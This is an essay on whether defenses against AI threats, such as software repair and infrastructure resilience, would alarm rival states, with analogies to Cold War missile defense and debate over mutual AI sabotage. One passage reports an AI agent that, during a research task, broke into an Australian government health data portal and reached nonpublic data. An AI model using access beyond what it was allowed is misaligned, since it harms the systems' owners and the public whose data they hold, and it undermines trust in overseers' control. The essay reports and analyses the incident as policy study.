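When an AI system does serious damage, the victims may not know whether a hostile state, a criminal or the system itself was responsible. This limits what a government can do, because it should not arrest, sanction or bomb anyone until it knows. According to Jackson, people taking part in RAND's exercises on imaginary AI crises often found that this uncertainty kept them from acting. Most resilience measures avoid this problem because they work regardless of who or what caused the damage. For example, a hospital with paper records can keep treating patients when its computers are shut down.

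Jackson presents this as an advantage for the country that prepares, but its rivals benefit too. If the power grid fails and a president has no other way to limit the damage, the president will be under pressure to blame somebody quickly. China is safer if American utilities can restore the power before American officials have to guess whether China cut it off.

Infrastructure is a partial exception, because Jackson wants operators to find out very quickly what went wrong. They need to know this to prevent it happening again and regain their customers' trust. But an engineer can often find and disconnect the program overloading a grid long before anyone learns who was behind it.

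An incident of this kind happened in Australia on June 18, 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise when it broke into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had reached nonpublic as well as public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. It did not reach individual medical records, but the Australian government took almost three months to learn of the breach, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

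The Australian hack was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI apologized and promised money for Australia's cyber defenses. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it also offered to help work out how developers and governments should respond to such behavior by AI, "whether malicious or unintentional."

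Nobody appears to have wanted to attack Australia, and the agent belonged to a company from an allied country. Better security on the portal could have kept out the agent, a thief or a foreign spy, without its administrators needing to know who was trying to get in.

The same accident could have been more dangerous between rivals. Suppose the portal had been Chinese, and its administrators had traced the intruder to an American company within a day. They would have had almost three months to suspect American intelligence before OpenAI explained the intrusion. In that case, the United States would have been better off if the portal had been harder to enter.

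### Missile shields against somebody else

American officials have also said that missile defenses were meant for threats other than an attack by their main rival. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, Robert McNamara warned that defending cities against the Soviet Union would feed an arms race, but announced that the United States would build a light missile defense anyway, at a cost of about $5 billion. The Pentagon soon named it Sentinel. McNamara said it would guard against China, which had tested its first hydrogen bomb three months earlier, and against an accidental launch by any nuclear power.

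President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had told him about the plan in early August. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, Rostow (1967) called the system "Chinese-oriented" but reminded Johnson that it could also do a good deal to protect Minuteman missiles from a Soviet attack. McNamara mentioned this second use publicly in his speech.

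The memo shows that the officials preparing to announce Sentinel were not very frightened of China, the country they said it would defend against. McNamara had some doubts about the dates by which China was supposed to have missiles able to reach the United States, though his speech would essentially accept them. Rostow saw "no reason for panic" because he thought Chinese leaders talked aggressively but acted cautiously, and that American retaliation would deter them. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until the early 1980s. The usual explanation for Sentinel is that Johnson wanted a missile defense to show Congress and the Joint Chiefs before the 1968 election.

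A Soviet planner also had to consider what Sentinel might become. McNamara admitted in San Francisco that people would press to expand it into a heavy defense against the Soviet Union, and said the country must resist them. In March 1969 President Nixon instead renamed the system Safeguard, moved its sites away from the cities and made defending Minuteman missiles its main purpose. This was less threatening to Moscow, but Nixon had changed the system's main target within eighteen months while keeping much the same interceptors and radars, and a later president could have changed it again.

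Thirty years later, the United States planned a missile defense against what officials called "rogue states," mainly North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that North Korea or Iran could build missiles able to do major damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to. North Korea soon fired a three-stage missile over Japan. The next year Congress made it national policy to deploy a defense against limited missile attack, "whether accidental, unauthorized, or deliberate." President Bill Clinton's administration planned to place 100 interceptors in Alaska, then expand to as many as 250 at two sites.

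### Why Russia and China were not reassured

Russia complained about 100 interceptors even though it had more than 6,000 deployed warheads at the time. Glaser and Fetter explain that if the United States launched a surprise attack while Russia's forces were at their normal level of readiness, Russia might have only about 150 warheads left to retaliate with.

The system's future size mattered more than its planned size. Suppose the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead and always destroyed it. The planned 250 interceptors could stop about 62 of the 150 warheads. The other 88 would get through, which would still be a catastrophe for the United States and probably enough to deter it. If the system grew to 600 interceptors, none would get through.

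Adding 350 interceptors would have been easier than setting up the radars, satellites and control systems, which take years to build, test and connect. Once those work, a country can expand its defense fairly quickly by buying more interceptors. Glaser and Fetter describe the limited system as a "running start" on a larger one. The United States was also planning many interceptors against shorter-range missiles, and Russia could fear that the Americans would connect them to the same network. Clinton's negotiators had already said they would want further changes to the ABM Treaty if the threat from rogue states grew.

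China had a more immediate problem, because even the first 100 interceptors might stop whatever survived an attack on its 20 or so long-range missiles. It had also heard some Americans suggest that the shield might be meant for China. Senator Jon Kyl said that, behind closed doors, people worried about "ultimate threats like China." Stephen Hadley, shortly before he became deputy national security adviser, wrote that the United States might have to build a defense against China if it kept threatening Taiwan.

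Glaser and Fetter thought Chinese leaders would become more suspicious even if they reasoned carefully, because building the shield was some evidence of hostility, just as building shelters can be. The evidence would be stronger if the shield was larger than the North Korean threat required.

The system was also poorly suited to stopping accidental and unauthorized launches. A single Russian submarine carried between 48 and 200 warheads, and anyone able to launch one land-based missile without permission could probably launch dozens. Russia might have responded to the system by keeping more missiles ready to fire, which would have made a mistaken launch more likely. A rival will naturally wonder what else a defense is for if it does little for one of its stated purposes.

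The United States could have chosen a design less threatening to Russia and China. A boost-phase interceptor hits a missile while its engines are still burning, so it must be launched from within several hundred kilometers of the enemy's launch site. Interceptors on ships in the Sea of Japan could have reached missiles rising from North Korea, but not those launched from deep inside Russia or China, so they could not have blocked Russian or Chinese retaliation whatever Washington later decided. Glaser and Fetter thought this the least provocative kind of missile defense, though they expected Russia and China to fear that deploying it would build support for a larger system.

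The United States did not expand its missile defense as quickly as feared. In two decades it installed only 44 interceptors, fewer than half the number planned for Clinton's first stage. But the 2025 order for Golden Dome went beyond rogue states to "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, terms that American officials normally use for Russia and China. A Russian planner who ignored the "rogue state" label in 2001 would have been wrong about the timing, but had good reason to doubt that the defense would stay limited to rogue states.

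### Whether the defense could grow

These cases suggest that a rival should ask whether the largest version of a defense that its owner could plausibly build could blunt the rival's retaliation, and whether the owner could expand the defense faster than the rival could respond. The announced target matters only if the design limits the defense to that target, as the short reach of a boost-phase interceptor would.

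A thin missile shield like those planned in 1967 and 1999 does badly on this test. Adding interceptors could make it a serious obstacle to a weakened retaliatory strike, and the slowest work would already be done. Against a country with only 20 missiles, it might be a serious obstacle even without more interceptors.

Software repair, by contrast, would leave other countries' nuclear deterrents intact. Even if AI systems could fix every known flaw in American software within hours, Russian and Chinese missiles could still destroy American cities, because the repairs would not stop a warhead in flight. At most, the repairs could take away the ability to retaliate by hacking. A government that had secretly gained access to American power or water systems for that purpose could lose that access.

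Disease surveillance also passes the test. Extending it from a few cities to every airport and sewage plant in the country would give earlier warning of outbreaks. That might weaken a biological attack but would not affect a nuclear one. It would even help the rival, since an outbreak that doctors contain in Chicago is less likely to reach Shanghai.

The answer could change if a country combined surveillance with vaccination against a germ it had secretly developed. Fearon lists the danger to a state's own population among the reasons governments have not used germs more often. A country that had vaccinated its people against its own germ would have less to fear from using it. Surveillance alone doesn't provide this protection, because it usually finds a germ after people have caught it. A large stock of vaccine against a disease that hardly anyone gets would give a rival more reason to worry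 than surveillance would.

In 2001 Russian planners could name each step from 100 interceptors to 600, but there is no similar path from repairing PHP code to stopping a missile. A Chinese planner unsure how far an AI defense might grow could still prepare for the "worst plausible case," as McNamara wanted American planners to do, and imagine a system that began by repairing websites and ended by disabling China's missiles. But the worst case has to be plausible. Fearon complains that if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, they can invent endless threats against which no policy would help. An AI system that could break into China's missile controls would be a weapon, and China would have good reason to fear it whether or not the United States also repaired its own websites.

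### Shutting out spies

Software repair creates one real conflict of interest. Criminals and foreign intelligence services often use the same flaws, so a repair keeps both out. For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into foreign computers. After someone stole the attack code, Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017. Two months later, North Korean hackers used the stolen code in WannaCry, an attack that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The victims included British hospitals and Russia's interior ministry.

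A Russian office that had installed the patch would have been safe from this method of attack, whether the attackers worked for North Korea or the NSA. The NSA would have lost a way into its computers, but American officials would have found it hard to object publicly to Russians updating Windows.

Losing a source of intelligence is much less serious than losing the ability to retaliate, but it can still do harm. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that watching each other made them safer. The ABM Treaty forbade either country to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that the other used to check compliance. Software repairs don't affect satellites, and an intelligence service that can no longer read a ministry's email can look for another flaw or bribe a clerk. But until it succeeds, its government will know less about what the other side is planning and may be more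 inclined to assume the worst.

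## Is there a mutual vulnerability that AI resilience could upset?

McNamara worried that American interceptors might take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Losing access to a foreign ministry's email is a much smaller loss. AI resilience could cause similar trouble only if countries now rely on some vulnerability to keep the peace and resilience would reduce that vulnerability.

There are three plausible candidates: each country's exposure to nuclear attack, the footholds hackers have gained in foreign power and water systems, and the exposure of AI projects to sabotage. Some strategists want governments to preserve the last of these.

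### What a rival could still destroy

Simple algebra shows why missile defense threatens nuclear deterrence and most AI resilience doesn't. Let *N* be the damage a rival's surviving nuclear forces could do, *C* the damage it could do by hacking and other non-nuclear means, and *T* the damage it must be able to threaten to deter an attack. The rival can deter an attack as long as *N* + *C* is at least *T*.

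If resilience removes a share *r* of the non-nuclear damage, the total damage is *N* + (1 − *r*)*C*. If *N* alone exceeds *T*, the total stays above *T* even when resilience removes all the non-nuclear damage. Missile defense reduces *N*, so it can bring the total below *T*.

In a made-up example, a rival expects 100 of its warheads to survive a surprise attack and believes it must be able to land 10 of them to deter such an attack. A missile shield that stops 95 percent of the warheads lets through only 5, which is too few. Cyber defenses that block 90 percent of the damage from hacking don't stop any of the 100 warheads.

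The exception is a country that builds both. Suppose the rival's hackers could do as much damage as 6 warheads, which is generous to the hackers:

| Defenses | Warheads that arrive | Hacking damage, in warheads | Total (10 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| 90% cyber resilience | 100 | 0.6 | 100.6 |
| 95% missile shield | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Both | 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

With the shield in place, the rival can only just deter an attack. Cyber resilience that removed more than a sixth of the hacking damage would bring the total damage it can threaten below the 10 needed to deter. A country with very few warheads could be in the same position even if its opponent had no shield. But its leaders would have to believe that hacking could make up for the missing warheads, and they can't know in advance whether a cyberattack will work.

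The example simplifies two things. Nobody knows *T* precisely, as McNamara's range of 22 million to 80 million deaths showed, although cyber resilience alone is harmless in the example for any *T* up to 100 warheads. Some resilience would also reduce *N* slightly, because a waterworks that people can run by hand would save lives after a nuclear attack too, but that saving is probably small compared with the damage from dozens of warheads.

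### Could AI end nuclear vulnerability?

The example assumes that many warheads would survive and reach their targets. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects this to remain true even if AI becomes far more capable than people. To end nuclear vulnerability, AI would have to give its owner either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defense, and he thinks both are unlikely.

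A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. If 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.9 percent of the time, all of them would work only 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent each, the figure would be 90 percent. AI might well make the equipment more reliable, but without a realistic test a president could not be sure whether the odds of success were closer to 37 percent or 90 percent.

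The target would adapt too. It could add decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Hacking those systems would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

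Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Some new missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers move large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and they might do the same with small nuclear devices. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, would travel underwater, where a missile shield wouldn't stop it.

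Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because of their cost, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of satellites to look for submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and certain lasers can detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow it. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which might reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider an attack.

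Missile defense would intercept whatever survived. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so defense costs more than attack. AI would reverse that if it cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. But that is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut Pimpale predicts would only make the two prices equal.

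Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which suggest that even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still pay for manufacturing, so their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of design and paperwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that an entire missile shield would become ten times cheaper.

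Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, gives a sense of how much missile defense would have to improve. Each of the 44 American interceptors has about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the misses were independent, four interceptors would stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time. At that rate, stopping 95 percent of the 100 warheads in the example would take about 400 interceptors. Pimpale imagines around 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thinks a country could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

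Pimpale may be right that the cost of defense protects retaliation less securely than it once did. Cheap hardware would also allow more tests and spares, which would partly answer Fearon's point about reliability. But it wouldn't stop a smuggled bomb, and Pimpale's argument depends on a country keeping its lead while its rival adapts. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, AI is likely to help those who hide nuclear forces as well as those who look for them. For example, underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, and fake images could mislead a satellite's operators. The essay concludes that decisive leads may be brief and hard to recognize.

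Rivals could act dangerously even if a disarming strike never becomes possible. Fearon himself warns that countries might compete to restore assured destruction, creating new risks in the process. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically. It might also threaten to set off a stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

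This dispute is about satellites, drones and interceptors, and neither side gives a rival much reason to fear a hospital's paper records. If AI produces a shield that works, the Cold War objection will apply to it in full, whatever its owners call it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says the "superweapons" AI might create include a missile defense that removes a rival's ability to strike back. But protecting nuclear command systems from hackers is as harmless as defending missile silos, because it leaves the country's cities exposed.

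### Hackers in the power and water systems

Countries also hold each other at risk, more modestly, by breaking into the computers that run essential services. Volt Typhoon is the Western name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has done this in the United States. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 joint advisory from the Australian government's cybersecurity center and agencies in allied countries, reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The group mostly uses real accounts and the tools already on a computer, a technique called "living off the land", so defenders have little malicious software to find.

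The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports the security firm Dragos's findings that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and that investigators may never discover some of the breaches. In April 2026 the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners warned that Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon, were working through hijacked home and small-office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

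In *Resilience in American Strategy Is More Important Than Ever*, Lonergan (2025) reports that American officials think China wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. Such disruption could slow the movement of American forces or pressure the public. China denies being behind the group. The United States appears to do something similar, since *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the country had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid.

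Resilience weakens this leverage because repairs and better monitoring can remove the intruders, and manual controls can limit the damage if the intruders stay. In the algebra above, both effects reduce *C* without changing *N*. Lonergan emphasizes recovery because some breaches are close to inevitable.

There is an argument that the world is safer with some of these footholds in place. A government that can cut off a rival's electricity has an option stronger than a protest but milder than a missile strike. Without such options, China might bomb a port during a war over Taiwan instead of disabling the port's computers. Rivals might also hesitate to attack each other's infrastructure while their own is exposed.

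Nuclear weapons don't fully replace this kind of leverage. Goldstein and Salib point out that a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high, and that American nuclear weapons did not keep Russia out of Ukraine. China would therefore lose real leverage if American utilities became hard to disrupt, even though its missiles could still destroy American cities.

Peace does not depend on hidden footholds in a rival's computer systems. A foothold can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, and a rival who finds it will try to remove it. A routine update can also close it unnoticed. Its owner therefore has a reason to use it early in a crisis, before it disappears, whereas the commander of a missile submarine can wait. Deterrence based on this kind of secret access would be much less reliable than nuclear deterrence.

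Governments have not agreed to leave their infrastructure exposed either. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime or otherwise in violation of international law. The norm is voluntary, and the intrusions show that it does little to stop governments from preparing attacks. But no government has claimed a right to access another country's water systems, whereas Soviet negotiators could say that the United States had agreed to limit its interceptors.

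Removing the footholds might also make nuclear war less likely. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If a town can restore its water in a day, a president is under less pressure to treat the attack as grounds for one.

### A proposal to keep AI projects exposed

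Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles the Cold War arrangement more closely, because its proponents want countries to deliberately stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that alone had superintelligence might dominate all the others, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. Other governments would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and expecting sabotage should discourage any government from trying to build superintelligence alone.

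The proposal describes a series of increasingly serious actions. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project and could then secretly corrupt the training of its models. If that failed, it could openly hack a data center's cooling or power supply, then strike the data center with missiles, and finally turn to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could usually stop well before missile strikes. They also think the arrangement already exists in a basic form, because AI companies are easy to spy on and nobody can defend a large above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

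MAIM fails if one country can make its AI project safe from sabotage. MAIM's proponents compare that danger to missile defense and cite the ABM Treaty as a model for agreements not to fortify data centers. They also doubt that fortification would work. Putting a huge data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. But even a rumor of such a project could frighten a rival. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a country could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project merely for building a large underground data center.

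Hardening AI projects therefore plays the role in MAIM that interceptors played in McNamara's argument. Making the general public more resilient does not, because MAIM only requires data centers to be vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents, and want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. A country could accept MAIM and still stock respirators and test sewage for pathogens.

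Software defenses for the public are harder to separate from defenses for AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a spy could get into most AI companies with one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. Fixing a flaw in Slack to protect hospitals from extortionists also protects the AI companies that use it. A sturdier power grid would likewise help the data centers connected to it. People can make these repairs without knowing about MAIM.

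Such repairs would not make an AI project safe, since a rival could still bribe an employee, block the supply of chips or fire a missile. They would mostly prevent the quieter kinds of sabotage, which could be worse than preventing every kind, because a rival that can no longer hack a project may have to choose between accepting it and bombing it. One policy that supporters of MAIM might favor, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is for AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what they were doing and sabotage them without violence. This is hard to reconcile with another aim of the MAIM proposal, keeping AI models away from criminals. There may be a level of security that keeps out a gang and lets in a major intelligence agency, but AI is making the skills of those agencies available to more people.

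### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In 2025, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned whether MAIM would deter anyone. They argued that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having a rival destroy it. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of success, a country that races for superintelligence still has a 10 percent chance of getting it, while a country that stops has none. Nuclear retaliation deters because it would leave the attacker far worse off than if it had not attacked. Sabotage would have to do some harm beyond destroying the program to have the same effect.

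Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM could be useful even if a country kept going. Rivals could reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, especially an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. A country might then choose a safer method. It would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it hardened its project anyway and refused to negotiate, they argue, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

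The last step repeats the mistake of treating every shelter as a sign that its builder plans to attack. Criminals and competitors want to steal a company's models, so the company has peaceful reasons to protect them. A rival should therefore infer little from security that most companies would buy. It could reasonably infer more from a vast bunker, which is too expensive to make sense as protection against thieves.

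MAIM also requires governments to recognize when to act. Everyone can identify a missile launch, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI improves in many small steps, and a country could approach superintelligence without any single step that clearly justified an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to monitor each other's progress than the MAIM proposal admits. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM would work only if leaders already believed in it, and it would probably be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

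Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has seemed eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor information makes a race to superintelligence dangerous whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Their case requires MAIM to hold for only some years, until countries can inspect each other's projects. They reject the objection that a saboteur might stay anonymous, because MAIM works by stopping a project and doesn't require the victim to know whom to punish.

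That is a reasonable answer on anonymity, but it shows how much MAIM differs from assured destruction. A nuclear power that relies on retaliation can wait until someone attacks it, whereas under MAIM a government has to act first, based on a forecast about a rival's AI project. The victim may then retaliate, and Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation might stop China from attacking an American project at all.

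RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* includes a simple model in which the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, and both countries would do better if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose sabotage. The model supports the claim that countries will be tempted to attack AI projects, but not the claim that the result will be a peaceful standoff.

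Delaney divides the forecast into parts and puts rough numbers on them. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find each part of the argument fairly likely and still doubt the conclusion.

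### Resilience as a source of stability

Some strategists draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War and want countries to protect their AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would back this promise with good intelligence and enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind. The most important element of the proposal is making the AI industry and society as a whole more resilient, which includes dispersing and defending data centers, protecting infrastructure and preparing people to work through disruptions.

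Mazarr argues that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to strike second, whereas under MAIM governments would have to keep threatening to strike first. Mazarr thinks this would make each side watch the other with something close to paranoia. He also doubts the threat would be credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

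*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws inspiration from developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to advanced AI goes and to keep the country's options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

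Both strategies fit AI resilience well where they protect the public. A country that expects to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do has less reason to attack the rival's project out of fear, so the rival is safer.

Protecting the AI project itself is more complicated, because a data center is only partly like a missile silo. A missile in a silo changes little for years, and countries usually protect it so that they can retaliate if attacked. An AI project keeps improving while it is protected. If the project could eventually disarm other countries, protecting it would look to them more like protecting a first-strike weapon under construction. If AI gives no country that kind of power, protection mostly removes the temptation to attack.

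Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with scientific and industrial benefits that take years to appear, so that no country suddenly becomes unbeatable. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think that once AI systems do the research themselves, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming. The mutual promises of restraint Mazarr proposes would help if progress is gradual, but, as Mazarr accepts, they would be weak protection if it is sudden, because the two governments trust each other so little.

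Some of the counters to enemy weapons in AGI Rideout could themselves alarm a rival. A method for spotting hostile drones should worry few people, but a better missile interceptor also counts as a counter, and McNamara's objection would apply to it. Whether the strategy calms a rival would therefore depend on which counters the United States chose.

### What protection costs

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why protecting an AI industry is difficult even if it's a good idea. He calls the general approach deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A country can intercept attackers, hide or strengthen its facilities, or keep spares so that the industry can survive any single loss.

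Denial has the advantage of not depending on a promise. A rival might doubt that the United States would risk a war over a damaged data center, but a second data center would take over the work regardless. The disadvantage is that the owner bears most of the burden in advance, including the delays and inconvenience of strict security. The more important a country thinks it is to reach advanced AI first, the less willing it will be to accept those delays. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and they may refuse to pay for protection they don't think they need.

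Partial protection can also be nearly useless, because an attacker will target whatever remains exposed. Denial works poorly against cheap attacks. If a hacking attempt costs $10,000 and has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 million in damage, the expected damage is $1 million, so a hostile government has good reason to keep trying. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost about that little. Threats of punishment might discourage such attacks, but only if the victim can work out who was responsible.

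Supporters of MAIM face a different trade-off. Mueller writes that a country "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He also doubts that the United States could make itself convincingly vulnerable, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several companies. Weak security at one company would do little to reassure China if another could carry on the work. A government request that a company stay vulnerable would also conflict with the company's need to protect its customers' data.

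Public resilience avoids much of this dilemma. Preparing a hospital to work without its computers doesn't make China less secure, because China's security was never supposed to depend on that hospital being vulnerable.

### Which vulnerabilities do governments accept?

Nuclear vulnerability is the only one of the three that major governments have written into a treaty, and its standing has weakened since the ABM Treaty ended in 2002. Russia and China still argue for mutual vulnerability, but the United States is trying to escape it with Golden Dome, and no American administration has formally accepted it with China. Mueller thinks it has always existed more because of the physics of missile defense than because Americans wanted to be vulnerable. It will therefore last as long as missiles can get through, even if governments reject it.

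No government publicly defends the hackers' footholds. Countries that have them deny it or keep quiet, and countries that find them in their own systems try to remove them. A government that loses a foothold may be angry, but the removal breaks no agreement, and the government still has its nuclear weapons.

Data centers are vulnerable today, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but no government has adopted MAIM as its policy, and Mazarr saw little sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking in those terms. Specialists still disagree about MAIM, and in October 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited conflicting views. If the two governments agreed to leave their AI projects open to sabotage, they would also have to decide what to do about ordinary software repairs, which would keep removing the vulnerabilities they had promised to preserve.

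## When could defenses against AI threats still alarm a rival?

A defense can alarm a rival even if it doesn't affect the rival's missiles. A country that feels safe from cyberattack or engineered disease might use such weapons more freely. A country about to lose its secret access to a rival's networks might use that access before the flaws that allow it are fixed. When one country's companies have the best tools for finding software flaws, other governments may suspect that those companies also help their own government carry out cyberattacks.

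### One-sided immunity

Exposure to cyberattack seems to make governments more careful. In January 2017 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, warned senators that people who live in glass houses should think before throwing rocks. He was explaining the mild American response to the theft of millions of government personnel records, which officials blamed on China. A country with stronger defenses might have responded more aggressively, or attacked first.

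A country would need stronger defenses to gain from some attacks than from others. Suppose a cyberattack would gain the attacker *G*, the victim could hit back in kind and do damage *D*, and the attacker's defenses would stop a share *r* of that damage. The attacker comes out ahead only if (1 − *r*)*D* is less than *G*, so *r* has to be greater than 1 − *G*/*D*. If the retaliation would do twice as much damage as the attack gains, the defenses have to stop more than half of it. If it would do a hundred times as much, they have to stop more than 99 percent. Partial protection is therefore more likely to encourage minor sabotage, which usually invites a minor response, than an attack on a whole country's power supply.

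Victims can also retaliate by other means, such as sanctions or missiles. If the harm from these alone would exceed *G*, the attack wouldn't be worthwhile even if the attacker had perfect cyber defenses.

No government could count on getting 99 percent of vulnerable systems repaired. Cisco's researchers thought about half of the systems exposed to the PHP flaws might never be repaired, even though the repair was free and the problem was well known. A government can order its own agencies to update their software, but its people also depend on small companies, and nobody checks whether those companies update theirs.

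To be safe from its own weapon, a state planning an attack would also have to repair the same flaw at home first. For widely used software, that means sending the repair to millions of computers, where a rival's engineers could compare the old and new versions, find the flaw, and fix it in their own systems. The attacker could keep the repair secret only on systems it runs privately, such as a military network.

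The harm from a cyberattack can also spread beyond its target. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. Russia launched the attack even though it was vulnerable too, so vulnerability doesn't always restrain an attacker. But fear of spreading harm has sometimes prevented an attack. *The New York Times* reported in 2009 that the Bush administration had dropped a plan to attack Iraq's banking computers before the 2003 invasion because officials worried that the damage would reach banks elsewhere in the Middle East and in Europe. Iraq had little ability to retaliate in kind, so better American defenses against Iraqi hackers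 would not have changed the decision.

Immunity to a contagious germ is even harder to achieve. To keep an outbreak from growing, a country must vaccinate a share (1 − 1/*R*)/*e* of its people, where *R* is the number of people each infected person would infect in a population with no immunity, and *e* is the share of vaccinated people in whom the vaccine blocks infection. With a vaccine that is 90 percent effective, the country must vaccinate 89 percent of its people if *R* is 5, and everyone if *R* is 10. Even if the United States vaccinated 95 percent of its 340 million people with a vaccine that was 95 percent effective, about 33 million would remain unprotected. Travelers would keep bringing the germ back from the country under attack, and the germ could mutate until the vaccine stopped working.

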